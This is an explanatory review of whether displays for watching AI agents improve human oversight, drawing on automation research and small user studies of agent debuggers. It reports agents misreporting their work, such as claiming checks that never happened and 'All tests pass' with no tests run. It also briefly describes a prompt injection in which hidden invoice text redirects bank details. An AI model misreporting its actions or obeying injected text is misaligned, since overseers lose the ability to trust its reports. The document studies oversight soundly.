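# Do Control Rooms for AI Agents Help People Understand What an Agent Is Doing?

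## What a control room for AI agents shows, and what it would mean for it to help

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through software, reads the result and chooses again. Each action, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button on a web page, is a tool call. An agent can make dozens of tool calls with nobody watching, so the companies that build agents have built displays for following them, from scrolling lists of actions to diagrams that redraw while the agent works. Here, "control room" means any display that lets a person watch, inspect or steer one or more agents.

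People who see more of what an agent does may understand it better, but "understand" can mean several things. A person using a control room might find a fact sooner, catch more mistakes, feel surer of their own verdict or hand the agent more work, and any one of these can happen without the others. Knowing where the material on the screen comes from helps to tell them apart.

### From an e-mail to a picture

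In an invented example, a clerk asks an agent to find supplier invoices in the mailbox and file them. The agent makes six tool calls: it searches the mailbox, opens a message from a paper merchant, downloads the attached PDF, extracts the text, creates a ledger entry and moves the PDF into the accounts folder. In its closing message, or self-report, it states that it filed an invoice for €1,480 and checked the amount against the purchase order. In fact the invoice was for €1,840, and the agent never opened a purchase order. Every tool call went through, so no warning appeared. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no visible failure.

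While the agent works, the software around the model records each tool call and its result in an execution log, which the agent does not write. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for such records, has the software store each operation as a "span", a timed entry that can sit inside a larger one. The documentation of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, lists the fields for a tool call: the tool's name, an identifier, the parameters and the result, if any. For the ledger entry, the parameters would include the figure 1480.

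How much the log contains depends on settings. The OpenTelemetry conventions require the type of operation to be recorded, but the messages sent to the model are opt-in, and the recording software may filter or shorten them. There is a good reason for this, since the messages may contain personal data. But the clerk's firm could end up with a log that shows when the agent called the model without the text the model received, and then nobody could work out whether the amount went wrong in the PDF extraction or afterwards.

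Displays also group an agent's actions. Six calls hardly need grouping, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, counted a median of 59 actions per session in a large collection of real coding work. GitHub, the code-hosting company, now groups similar tool calls in its session logs to reduce noise (*Introducing the Agents tab in your repository*, 2026). *Agent Graphs*, the manual for another monitoring product, Langfuse, describes two ways of drawing the same run. The default view merges all steps with the same name into one box with a counter, and the expanded view shows a box for every call. If the agent had entered the invoice twice, the merged view would show one "create entry" box with a small 2 on it, and the expanded view would show two boxes. The manual says "Neither is 'correct'", which is fair, though a hurried clerk would be more likely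 to spot the double payment in the expanded view.

Last, software draws the grouped records as rows, bars or boxes with arrows, and any faults in the records carry over into the drawing. Honeycomb's timeline gives each agent its own lane, labeled with the agent's recorded name. If a developer forgot to set the name, the lane reads "Unknown", according to Honeycomb. Langfuse can infer a graph from the timing and nesting of the records alone. An arrow then means that one step came after another or inside it, but a viewer may easily think the output of one step fed the next, which timing cannot establish.

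### Three kinds of content

The person sees the trace, which is everything the display shows about the run, including the plan, stated reasoning, actions, results, screenshots and summaries. These parts come from different sources and fail in different ways.

Events recorded by software are the most reliable information a control room shows. They can have gaps and wrong labels, as described above, and people can also read too much into them. For example, the ledger program returned a success message because 1480 is a valid number, so the log entry is accurate even though the invoice is wrong.

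The agent writes its own plan, running commentary and self-report, so the model that misread the PDF also writes the account of reading it. Real agents have made claims like the one about the purchase order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found "All tests pass" in the self-report of a session in which no test had run. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports that omission makes up the largest part of the gap between what agents did and what they reported.

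The remaining material, which includes summaries, status marks and some graphs, is derived from the other two. Some of it comes from a fixed rule, as with Langfuse's inferred arrows, and some from a second model. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen for running many sessions of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, side by side. Each row has a one-line summary, which a small second model writes whenever the agent finishes a turn and every few minutes during a long one. Between those updates, the same line shows recent output from the session itself. The agent's stated reasoning can also be a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that a different model writes the reasoning text developers receive, summarizing the original, which no setting returns.

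A second model can also judge whether the run succeeded, but such judgements are wrong fairly often. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 runs of phone-operating agents as successes or failures, then gave the same runs to several models under several methods of judging. The best combination matched the human label 90.9 per cent of the time and the worst 76.4. In the hardest cases, one model tended to pass failed runs and another to fail successful ones. (Pairs of human labellers agreed on only 88.4 per cent of runs before settling their disagreements, so some runs are hard to judge.) Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested a model that checked agents' claims against the log, and it did worse. In a hand-coded sample, it accepted 29 of the 36 claims that the log supported but also 37 of the 63 that the log did not support,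 so its approval would give the clerk very little evidence that a claim was sound.

### The forms, and the people in front of them

The simplest form is the activity feed, a running list of what the agent does. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes one for the company's coding agent, Copilot, which shows the agent's reasoning and tool use in one log. The person watching can stop the session or type a correction, which the agent acts on after its current tool call. A timeline also shows how long each step takes and which steps run inside others. In Dataiku's *Agent Run Inspector*, a timeline runs alongside a live graph, and a side panel shows each step's inputs and outputs. When a step fails inside a larger one, the display marks the larger one as failed too, so an error in a nested step is visible at the top level. According to the manual, steps that run in parallel are not shown live.

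A state graph draws an agent's steps or states as nodes and their order as edges. Mohith Shrivastava of Salesforce, who built a viewer of this kind, describes how one part of his agent handed a task to another part four times, and the backward arrows on the graph made the loop obvious. He is praising his own tool, but the example is believable because a loop changes the shape of the graph, as does a missing step. Misreading the invoice doesn't change the shape, so the graph of that run would look exactly like the graph of a run that entered €1,840.

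The step-through debugger also lets a developer intervene in a run. LangChain's *How to use Studio* describes how to pause a run before or after any node, edit the node's output, and start a new branch from that point. This is the only form that lets a developer experiment. For example, if the developer corrects the extracted text and the ledger entry then comes out right, the fault was in the extraction.

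Developers are also an unusual audience, because they often open the display already knowing that something broke, and they know how the agent should work. An end user, such as the clerk, has to decide whether to believe the agent when it has reported that the task is done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, a research system that gives such users a live view of the browser the agent is operating and stored screenshots of where it has been. Some products offer each audience its own view. LangChain, for example, has a detailed graph mode and a plainer chat mode that it recommends to business users.

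Someone who runs twenty agents at once also has to decide which of them to look at, and fleet overviews are meant to help with this. Anthropic's version sorts sessions into groups such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", with a yellow icon for a session that is waiting, green for success and red for an error. Its manual suggests that a short preview panel is usually enough, so operators mostly don't need to open the full transcript. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it risks missing silent defects. The clerk's run ended without an error, so the operator would have no reason to check it more closely.

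People watching a demonstration have no run of their own to judge. A presenter might show them a prompt injection, an attack placed in material that the agent reads, first succeeding and then being blocked. For example, hidden text in an invoice might tell the agent to change the supplier's bank details. The presenter chooses the run, the attack and when to stop, so the demonstration should be judged by what the audience believes afterwards about other agents and other attacks.

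### What would count as help

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight of automated decisions effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". For a control room, the easiest outcome to improve is lookup, meaning how quickly and accurately a person can answer a question such as "what amount did the agent enter?" It is also the least ambitious outcome, because a clerk can find "1480" in two seconds without ever comparing it with the PDF.

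Error detection is the harder test. The error detection rate is the share of faulty runs that people recognise as faulty. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of good runs that they wrongly reject, because a person who rejects every run detects every fault. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem for this reason, and adds that detecting an error helps only if the person can then intervene effectively. Human-factors researchers use a broader concept, situation awareness, which also includes predicting what the system will do next.

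Confidence is how sure people are of their own judgement. Trust is how willing they are to rely on the agent. Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the person is right, or how closely trust matches how often the agent is right.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. An agent completes 100 runs, 80 good and 20 faulty. One group of people judges the runs from a plain log, and another judges them from a control room.

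| | Plain log | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Good runs rejected (false alarms) | 10 | 2 |
| Faulty runs caught (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Faulty runs accepted (missed) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 80 | 84 |

With the control room, correct judgements rise from 80 to 84. A vendor could truthfully advertise that gain, but missed faults also rise from 10 to 14, so the detection rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Overall accuracy is a weak measure because somebody who accepted every run without looking would also score 80. It becomes weaker as faults become rarer. If only 5 runs in 100 were faulty and people judged runs the same way, the control room would raise accuracy from about 86 to about 94 per cent, but people using it would still miss 70 per cent of the faults, compared with 50 per cent without it.

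Whether the control room in this example is worse than the plain log depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. If a missed fault is *k* times as bad, the total harm is 10*k* + 10 with the plain log and 14*k* + 2 with the control room, so the control room is better only when *k* is below 2. Here it is probably worse, because a wrong payment probably does much more than twice the harm of the few minutes a clerk spends rechecking a good invoice.

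Signal detection theory shows something else in the same figures. It separates sensitivity, how well people can tell faulty runs from good ones, from their threshold for calling a run faulty. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the plain log this gives 0 + 1.15 = 1.15, and for the control room −0.52 + 1.96 = 1.44. On the theory's standard assumptions, people with the control room were somewhat *better* at telling the runs apart. They were also much readier to accept, and the second change swamped the first. Had they kept the old false-alarm rate of 12.5 per cent, they would have caught about 12 of the 20 faults. So a designer who saw only the missed faults might throw away a useful display when the thing to fix was the impression of order and competence that it gave.

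People's confidence can change independently of their accuracy. Suppose people with the plain log are right 80 per cent of the time and are on average 80 per cent sure of their verdicts, so their average confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose people with the control room are right 84 per cent of the time but are on average 95 per cent sure. They overestimate their accuracy by 11 points.

Trust should also be measured against the agent's record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish trust from trustworthiness, following the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See: people may rely on a system more or less than its performance warrants. The agent in the example got 80 runs right. People with the plain log accepted 80 runs, though some of those were faulty, and people with the control room accepted 92. At least part of the added trust is overreliance, since 4 of the 12 additional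 runs accepted were faulty. If the agent had got 97 runs in 100 right, the same increase would have brought people's trust closer to the level its performance warranted. A questionnaire on which people only reported more trust would look the same in both cases.

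## What research on older automation and on explanations predicts

Researchers have spent decades measuring how well pilots, plant operators and soldiers supervise machines. Most of those machines did one narrow job, such as planning a route or starting up a reactor, and they failed in different ways from AI agents. But the people supervising them had the same limits of attention and memory as people supervising agents, so findings about the people carry over better than findings about the machines.

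### The case for showing more

Most displays are based on the theory that people supervise a machine badly when they can't see what it is doing. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before it. A clerk who sees 1480 in the ledger has reached the first level. The clerk reaches the second by realising that this contradicts the invoice, and the third by foreseeing that the firm will underpay the paper merchant by €360. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* presents attention and working memory as critical limits. A display can reduce the demands on both by showing facts that a person would otherwise have to find or remember.

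In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues turned the three levels into guidance for designing displays, called the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. The display should show what the agent is trying to do, then why, then what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. The clerk might read that the agent is filing an invoice, that the figure 1480 came from the PDF's total line, and that the scan is blurred. The warning about the scan would probably help the most, because the clerk would then check the PDF.

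John Lee and Katrina See wanted people's trust in automation to match its capability. They recommended showing its purpose, process and past performance, along with simplified intermediate results, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). A trace shows a lot of the agent's process, but the trace of one run doesn't show how often the agent gets invoices right, which the clerk needs to know to decide how much to check.

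The source of the trust may matter too. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues of simulated drone swarms. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency led to more correct rejections.

### A convoy and three kinds of message

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory study, tested one part of the transparency model. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, supervised a simulated convoy while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours over three missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from messages in which the commander reported whether a hazard on the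 map was real or had cleared.

Each group of 20 saw a different kind of message. The percentages follow from the group averages.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Wrong suggestions caught |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion only | 3.25 | 46% |
| The suggestion and the reason | 1.14 | 81% |
| The suggestion, the reason and the age of the information | 2.65 | 56% |

Giving a reason helped a great deal, but adding the reason's age undid most of the gain. The group that saw only the reason did significantly better than each of the others. The remaining gap, between 3.25 and 2.65, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.7, so the experiment can't show whether giving a reason with its age is any better than giving no reason.

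Wright and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected the extra information to overload people. They also describe the added detail as ambiguous. A participant who learns that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether that is too old. A plain reason may have helped because participants could check it. If the agent gives fog as its reason and the commander has just said that the fog has cleared, the suggestion is wrong. In a second experiment, where participants also received information about the alternative route, RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers conclude that better information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing detail about the agent.

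RoboLeader's reasons were part of the experiment's design, so participants could treat them as a true account of what each suggestion was based on. A language-model agent, however, writes its own reasons, and they may not match what produced the action.

Mercado and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Their participants directed several unmanned vehicles with an agent that offered a first and a second plan for each mission and was wrong in three out of eight missions. Performance rose with transparency, and people did not slow down or have a heavier workload. Trust also rose, although the agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. That would have been a warning sign on its own, and it looks harmless only because performance rose too.

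### What the wider set of experiments found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency, and workload was higher in only two studies. Nine studies measured situation awareness, which improved in some and stayed the same in others. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, often students.

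One study in the review measured situation awareness with both a test and self-ratings. Participants did better on the test of what they knew about the situation, but their ratings of their own awareness did not improve. This is the reverse of the usual worry about displays, which is that people will feel they know more when they don't. The reviewers suspect that the ratings reflect confidence more than awareness.

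The studies closest to a control room for AI agents are three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays included automatic activity drawn next to the plant component involved. Operators with these displays responded faster to upsets, detected deviations better and had lower workload. In the third, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current step, alerts and history. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations and verified less. They may have been watching the agent instead of the plant. The kind of automation changed along with the position of the information, so the position may not have caused the difference, but a state graph in its own window looks much more like the displays in the third experiment.

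Later work with professionals is more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe reports in a dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, that transparency affected awareness and performance in this setting, but not workload, and argues for building transparency into such systems.

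### Why people stop checking

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) made the classic case for caution. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate her argument that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, which leaves the operator least prepared when they have to step in. The skill declines for lack of practice, which a display of facts can't provide.

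Complacency can set in much sooner. A person with several things to do gives less attention to the one that usually goes well. Wright and colleagues list high workload, inexperience and consistently reliable systems among the conditions that encourage complacency. It is partly sensible. Suppose checking an invoice takes the clerk three minutes. The clerk finds an error for every half hour of checking if one invoice in 10 is wrong, but for every ten hours if one in 200 is wrong, and few people will keep that up. A display could help by making the check quicker or by showing which invoices most need one. Adding detail that the clerk has to read would make the problem worse.

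Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A clerk with this bias opens the PDF but reads a smudged figure as 1480 because the agent did, whereas a complacent clerk never opens it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. The two problems still call for different designs, because the complacent clerk needs a reason to look, while the biased clerk needs to read the invoice before seeing the agent's figure.

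### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve correctly opened when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but failed to close when the pressure fell. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The control room had a lamp for this valve, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and they did not heed other signs that it was still open.

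The lamp was one fault among several. The operators were poorly trained for such an accident. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The panel showed the coolant's temperature and pressure, but nothing showed directly that this combination meant the water was turning into steam. In Endsley's terms, the operators had the facts for the first level of awareness but very little help with the second.

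The general lesson is to distinguish an instruction from its result. When a control room marks an agent's step as done, the mark could mean that the agent issued a command, that the receiving program accepted it, or that things are now as the user wanted. For the clerk's invoice, only the first two are true. A person or program would have to compare the ledger with the invoice to find the error, because rereading the ledger entry would only return 1480 again.

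A misleading lamp can also be worse than no lamp, because without it the operators would have had to judge the valve from the other signs, which were accurate. A green mark beside the clerk's finished run could do similar harm if the clerk relies on it instead of opening the invoice.

### Explanations of single predictions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works know when to overrule it, as researchers who build machine-learning models have long hoped. In randomised experiments with 3,800 participants, the models behaved identically and differed only in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see their workings. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped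 them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much to take in.

So people can understand a model better yet catch fewer of its errors. In the convoy experiment, however, seeing the agent's reason greatly improved error detection, possibly because participants could compare it with a message from someone else. A model's workings show how it reached an answer but give no separate evidence that the answer is right. No experiment here tested that explanation directly.

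Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two visual tools. One draws the effect of each input as a curve, and the other, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. They interviewed six people about common problems in their work, observed 11 data scientists trying to uncover such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197 data scientists. According to Jude's (2020) summary of the paper, the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. They were professionals using software built for them, much like developers using a visual debugger.

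These studies concern one prediction at a time, and agents act over many steps. In one respect this makes checking easier. A trace contains actions with recorded results, and a person can compare some of those with the world, whereas nobody can look up the correct weight for an input. But there is much more to read. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time, that errors are independent and that it never recovers from one. Over 59 steps, the median length of a coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, the chance of a faultless run is

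0.995⁵⁹ ≈ 0.74,

so about a quarter of the runs are faulty. A person reading step by step would still see 199 sound steps for every bad one. That is just the experience that encourages complacency, although the runs as a whole fail often enough to need careful checking.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's argument further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, with more material to review than anyone can get through. Users start to approve requests without reading them closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill needed to review it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and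 plans that are easy to skim.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on other people's studies, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of its argument than for others. There is direct evidence that people take shortcuts with agents. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lost skills comes mostly from people who used AI or other automation to do the work, such as writing essays, so it is less informative about people whose job was to check. A clerk who compares every invoice with the ledger is still practising, unlike one who just clicks "approve", so the evidence better fits the narrower claim that passive approval erodes skill. The training loop is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".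 Confirming it would take evidence that training on careless approvals makes later agents more likely to win approval for faulty work.

A weaker overseer doesn't always lead to more harm. If 10 runs in 100 are faulty and the clerk catches 60 per cent of them, four get through. If a better agent produces only two faulty runs in 100 and the clerk, now out of practice, catches 40 per cent, about one gets through. Whether harm also falls depends on how serious the remaining faults are. Mitchell and colleagues think they are the more serious ones, because automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations that demand deep familiarity. This is plausible but needs to be measured.

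Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will solve the problem, and that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. To the first, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they unfold. (People may also adapt by approving faster.) To the third, they reply that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They partly agree with the second, which a maker of control rooms would probably raise, but they say that following an explanation takes the same abilities that AI use weakens, and that no interface can fully cure the fatigue of a long session. The fatigue point is stronger because it holds even if people lose no skill.

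Their remedies go well beyond the display. The table pairs four of them with the problem each addresses and a likely cost.

| Problem | Remedy | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer sways the reviewer | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing it | Extra time on every case |
| Constant requests for approval | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | A small fault is easier to miss in a large batch |
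| Nobody knows whether reviewers still catch errors | The employer plants known errors and counts how many they catch | Workplace surveillance |
| Reviewers lose the underlying skill | They regularly do the task without AI | Some of the time the agent saved |

Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the error detection rate directly and give reviewers practice with failures. A precise estimate requires a fairly large number of them, though. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking summaries of a trace against the raw log, which would reveal when a summary lists a check against a purchase order but the log does not. They want employers and developers to combine several remedies, but they have not tested the combination,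 and they note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

### What experiments on agents should find

If the older research carries over to AI agents, control rooms should be more reliable at helping people look things up than at helping them detect errors. People may also become better at describing how the agent works without catching more of its mistakes. Evidence that people catch more silent defects with a control room than with a plain log, at the same false-alarm rate, would count against these predictions.

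The content of a display should matter more than the amount of detail. Showing the agent's claim beside evidence from another source, such as a ledger entry beside the invoice, should help people catch errors. Showing more of the agent's reasoning should help less, and may lead people to accept bad runs as well as good ones. A moderate amount of detail should work better than the result alone or the agent's full output.

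State graphs should help people notice faults that change the graph's shape, but do little to help them notice wrong numbers. People's confidence may rise in both cases, because the display looks just as orderly when a number is wrong.

People are also likely to catch a smaller share of errors during long sessions and as agents become more reliable. In the convoy experiment, a third of the suggestions were wrong, and people worked for about two hours. Agent experiments run under similar conditions will probably overstate how alert people would be at work. A fairer test would make faults rare and bring the same people back over several weeks.

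## Experiments with visual debuggers for developers

In 2025 and 2026, five research groups built visual debuggers or similar control rooms for agents and tested them with 57 people in total. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether such tools help developers, but they are small. In most of them, participants also knew from the start that they were looking for faults.

### Editing a message and running again

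For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five Microsoft developers who build teams of cooperating agents. The agents might exchange 50 to 100 messages or more on a single task, and the developers saved these to a text file to read afterwards. To test a change, they had to restart the whole run and wait. Because language models don't respond the same way every time, the original error might not come back.

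AGDebugger lists the messages between agents and lets a developer pause the agents or deliver messages one at a time. Its main feature is a reset, which lets the developer return to any message, rewrite it and continue from there. To make this possible, the software saves the state of every agent before delivering each message. For example, if one agent told another to find the baseball player with the most walks, the developer can change this to "sort the table by walks and read the first row" and see whether the answer improves. The old run stays available, and an overview shows each version as a column of small rectangles, one per message.

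The reset is only approximate. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger restores the address and the position on the page, but not all of the page's state. It also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an e-mail. If the clerk's agent went back to the moment before it created the ledger entry, the old entry could still be there, and the new run might add a second.

In the first part of the experiment, six people with computer science backgrounds each diagnosed two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked resets and the overview. They had 15 minutes per run and saw the agents' wrong answer and the right one. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages. They read for about 10 minutes before trying an edit, which left little time for editing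 to help.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer, and two succeeded. Participants rated the reset 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1, and Epperson and colleagues report that editing refined participants' understanding of how the agents worked. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much they would have learned by reading a log and restarting the run.

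Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, a general difficulty with rerunning agents. Suppose the clerk's agent misreads a blurred invoice in three runs out of 10. A developer rewrites an instruction, reruns the agent and gets the correct amount, €1,840. That would have happened 70 per cent of the time without the edit. The developer would need nine correct reruns in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). AGDebugger marks each version of a benchmark task with a tick or a cross, and a single tick is easy to mistake for proof. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. That seems right, although it uses some of the time the reset saved.

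### Finding a bug behind a success message

The clearest improvement in finding faults comes from *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), a tool for developers of coding agents. It shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent's program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. A model summarizes each message in one sentence, and developers can click to read the full text. AgentStepper saves the state of the code after every tool call, so developers can see exactly what changed. They can also use breakpoints to pause the agent before or after a call, step forward one event at a time, and edit a prompt, a reply, a tool call or its result before the agent continues.

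Twelve students and doctoral candidates took part, half with AgentStepper and half with raw logs in an ordinary code editor. They first answered 14 questions about a run in which the agent got stuck making the same edit over and over. The median score was 64 per cent with the logs and 67 per cent with AgentStepper, which is hardly a difference. They then had 12 minutes to find the bug behind each of two failed runs. People with the logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, and people with AgentStepper in 6 of 10. (The researchers left out one person who already knew the agents.)

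Hutter and Pradel report the difference in bug finding as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for either bug alone and about 0.07 for the two combined. The combined figure also treats each person's two attempts as if they came from different people. The result is promising, but somebody should repeat the experiment with a larger group.

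One of the bugs suggests how AgentStepper may have helped. A code-repair agent tried to change a file and received a success message from the tool it called, but the code never changed. The lamp at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way. Someone reading the log would have little reason to doubt the message, but someone using AgentStepper could compare the code before and after the call and see that nothing had changed. The older research suggests that this kind of evidence, from a source other than the message, is what helps people catch errors. However, participants also had the one-sentence summaries, so the experiment can't show how much the code comparison contributed. They also knew that the run had failed, which was itself a reason to doubt the message.

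Breakpoints and live editing probably contributed little, because participants worked from recorded runs loaded into the tool.

People using AgentStepper rated their frustration at an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 for people using logs. They also felt significantly more successful on the comprehension questions, although their median score was only three points higher. This is limited but fairly direct evidence that a display can improve people's sense of understanding a run more than their actual understanding.

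### Tools that point to the suspicious step

Participants in the AGDebugger experiment spent most of their time reading, so an obvious next step is to show people where to look. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners, including two domain experts who knew little about AI. One interviewee complained that agents carry on "even though nothing went right". Their tool turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, with boxes that light up as the run proceeds. A second model scores each task's output against its stated goal and any feedback users have typed in, and a ring around the task's box shows the average of past scores. Users can then edit the agents' instructions and rerun the workflow.

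Eight people tried to improve two deliberately poor workflows, one for designing a web page and one for writing a literature review. They used XAgen for one, and raw logs plus a commercial dashboard for the other. They rated XAgen higher on all four questionnaire measures, which included understanding and satisfaction, and they liked the flowchart best. These ratings reflect how the tools felt to use, and Wang and colleagues still plan to measure how quickly people find errors and how accurately they correct them. They also plan to test XAgen with one feature removed at a time.

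Some participants copied the automatic judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions, and one found its feedback sometimes more thorough than their own. Copying saves effort when the judge is right. But a person who passes one model's opinion to another uses little of their own judgement, and the tests on phone-operating agents showed that automatic judges make many mistakes.

In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured both confidence and success. MUSE monitors an agent that does data science and divides its log into stages, such as cleaning the data or training a model. It describes each stage at five levels of detail, from a title to the raw code, and a model attaches warnings to stages that look suspicious. The user can ask for the reason for a warning, choose a suggested fix, or ask MUSE to check a result, which it may do by writing and running a separate script.

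In the MUSE experiment, fifteen people, many of them not professional developers, each used one of three displays. Five saw raw logs, five saw layered summaries with warnings they could not act on within the display, and five used MUSE. Each participant had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. The layered summaries were modelled on an earlier tool for developers. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tool significantly improved how well and how quickly developers identified failures.

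| | Raw logs | Layered summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly (of 10) | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Average time per task | 26 min | 19 min | 17 min |
| Average confidence in the result (7-point scale) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

People using MUSE and people using layered summaries succeeded equally often, and nearly twice as often as people using raw logs. But people using MUSE were much more confident than people using the summaries, who were less confident than even the people using raw logs. Confidence may have depended on how easily people could check things, since people using the summaries saw warnings that they couldn't easily resolve, and one felt there was "no way to verify the results directly".

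MUSE didn't necessarily make people overconfident, because nine of the 10 results from the people who used it were right. The people with layered summaries were probably too unsure. The groups were also so small that one person could shift the average noticeably, and one of the five participants with raw logs was "very confident that AI can do everything right".

However, the success rates are weak evidence of participants' judgement, because they seem mainly to reflect who finished in time. All seven failed tasks, across the three displays, lasted the full 30 minutes, and nobody stopped early with a result that the experimenters then rejected. To test whether MUSE's users were too trusting, the researchers would have needed to give them some finished results that looked fine but were wrong. Trust ratings were far higher for MUSE's outputs than for the other two displays, but the experiment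 had no mix of good and bad results to compare those ratings with.

People using MUSE fixed more of the problems they were warned about, 2.8 on average against 0.8 with the layered summaries. This is the experiment's best evidence for letting people act where they see a problem. Fixing more problems didn't lead to more successful tasks, perhaps because with nine in 10 tasks succeeding, there was little room for improvement.

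Another possible reason is that many warnings were about risky habits rather than definite errors. The most common type, at 56 per cent, was about code that assumed a column existed without checking, which does no harm if the column is there. People were most willing to act on warnings about evaluation, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. However, Chen and colleagues had instructed the agent to use a single split. Following the warning is still sensible, but a person who accepts a suggested fix for a built-in weakness hasn't necessarily learned to spot an unexpected mistake.

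### Looking things up and noticing errors

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of how a display arranges information. AgentGUI draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Opening a desk shows an activity feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, a list of commands, a technical log and previews of the agent's files. The user can interrupt an agent with a message, change its task or give the task to a different model.

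The researchers compared AgentGUI with the dashboard that comes with Hermes, the open-source agent they used. The dashboard is a visual tool, which makes it a tougher baseline than a raw log. Both displays gave access to the same kinds of information, so the comparison was about how that information was arranged.

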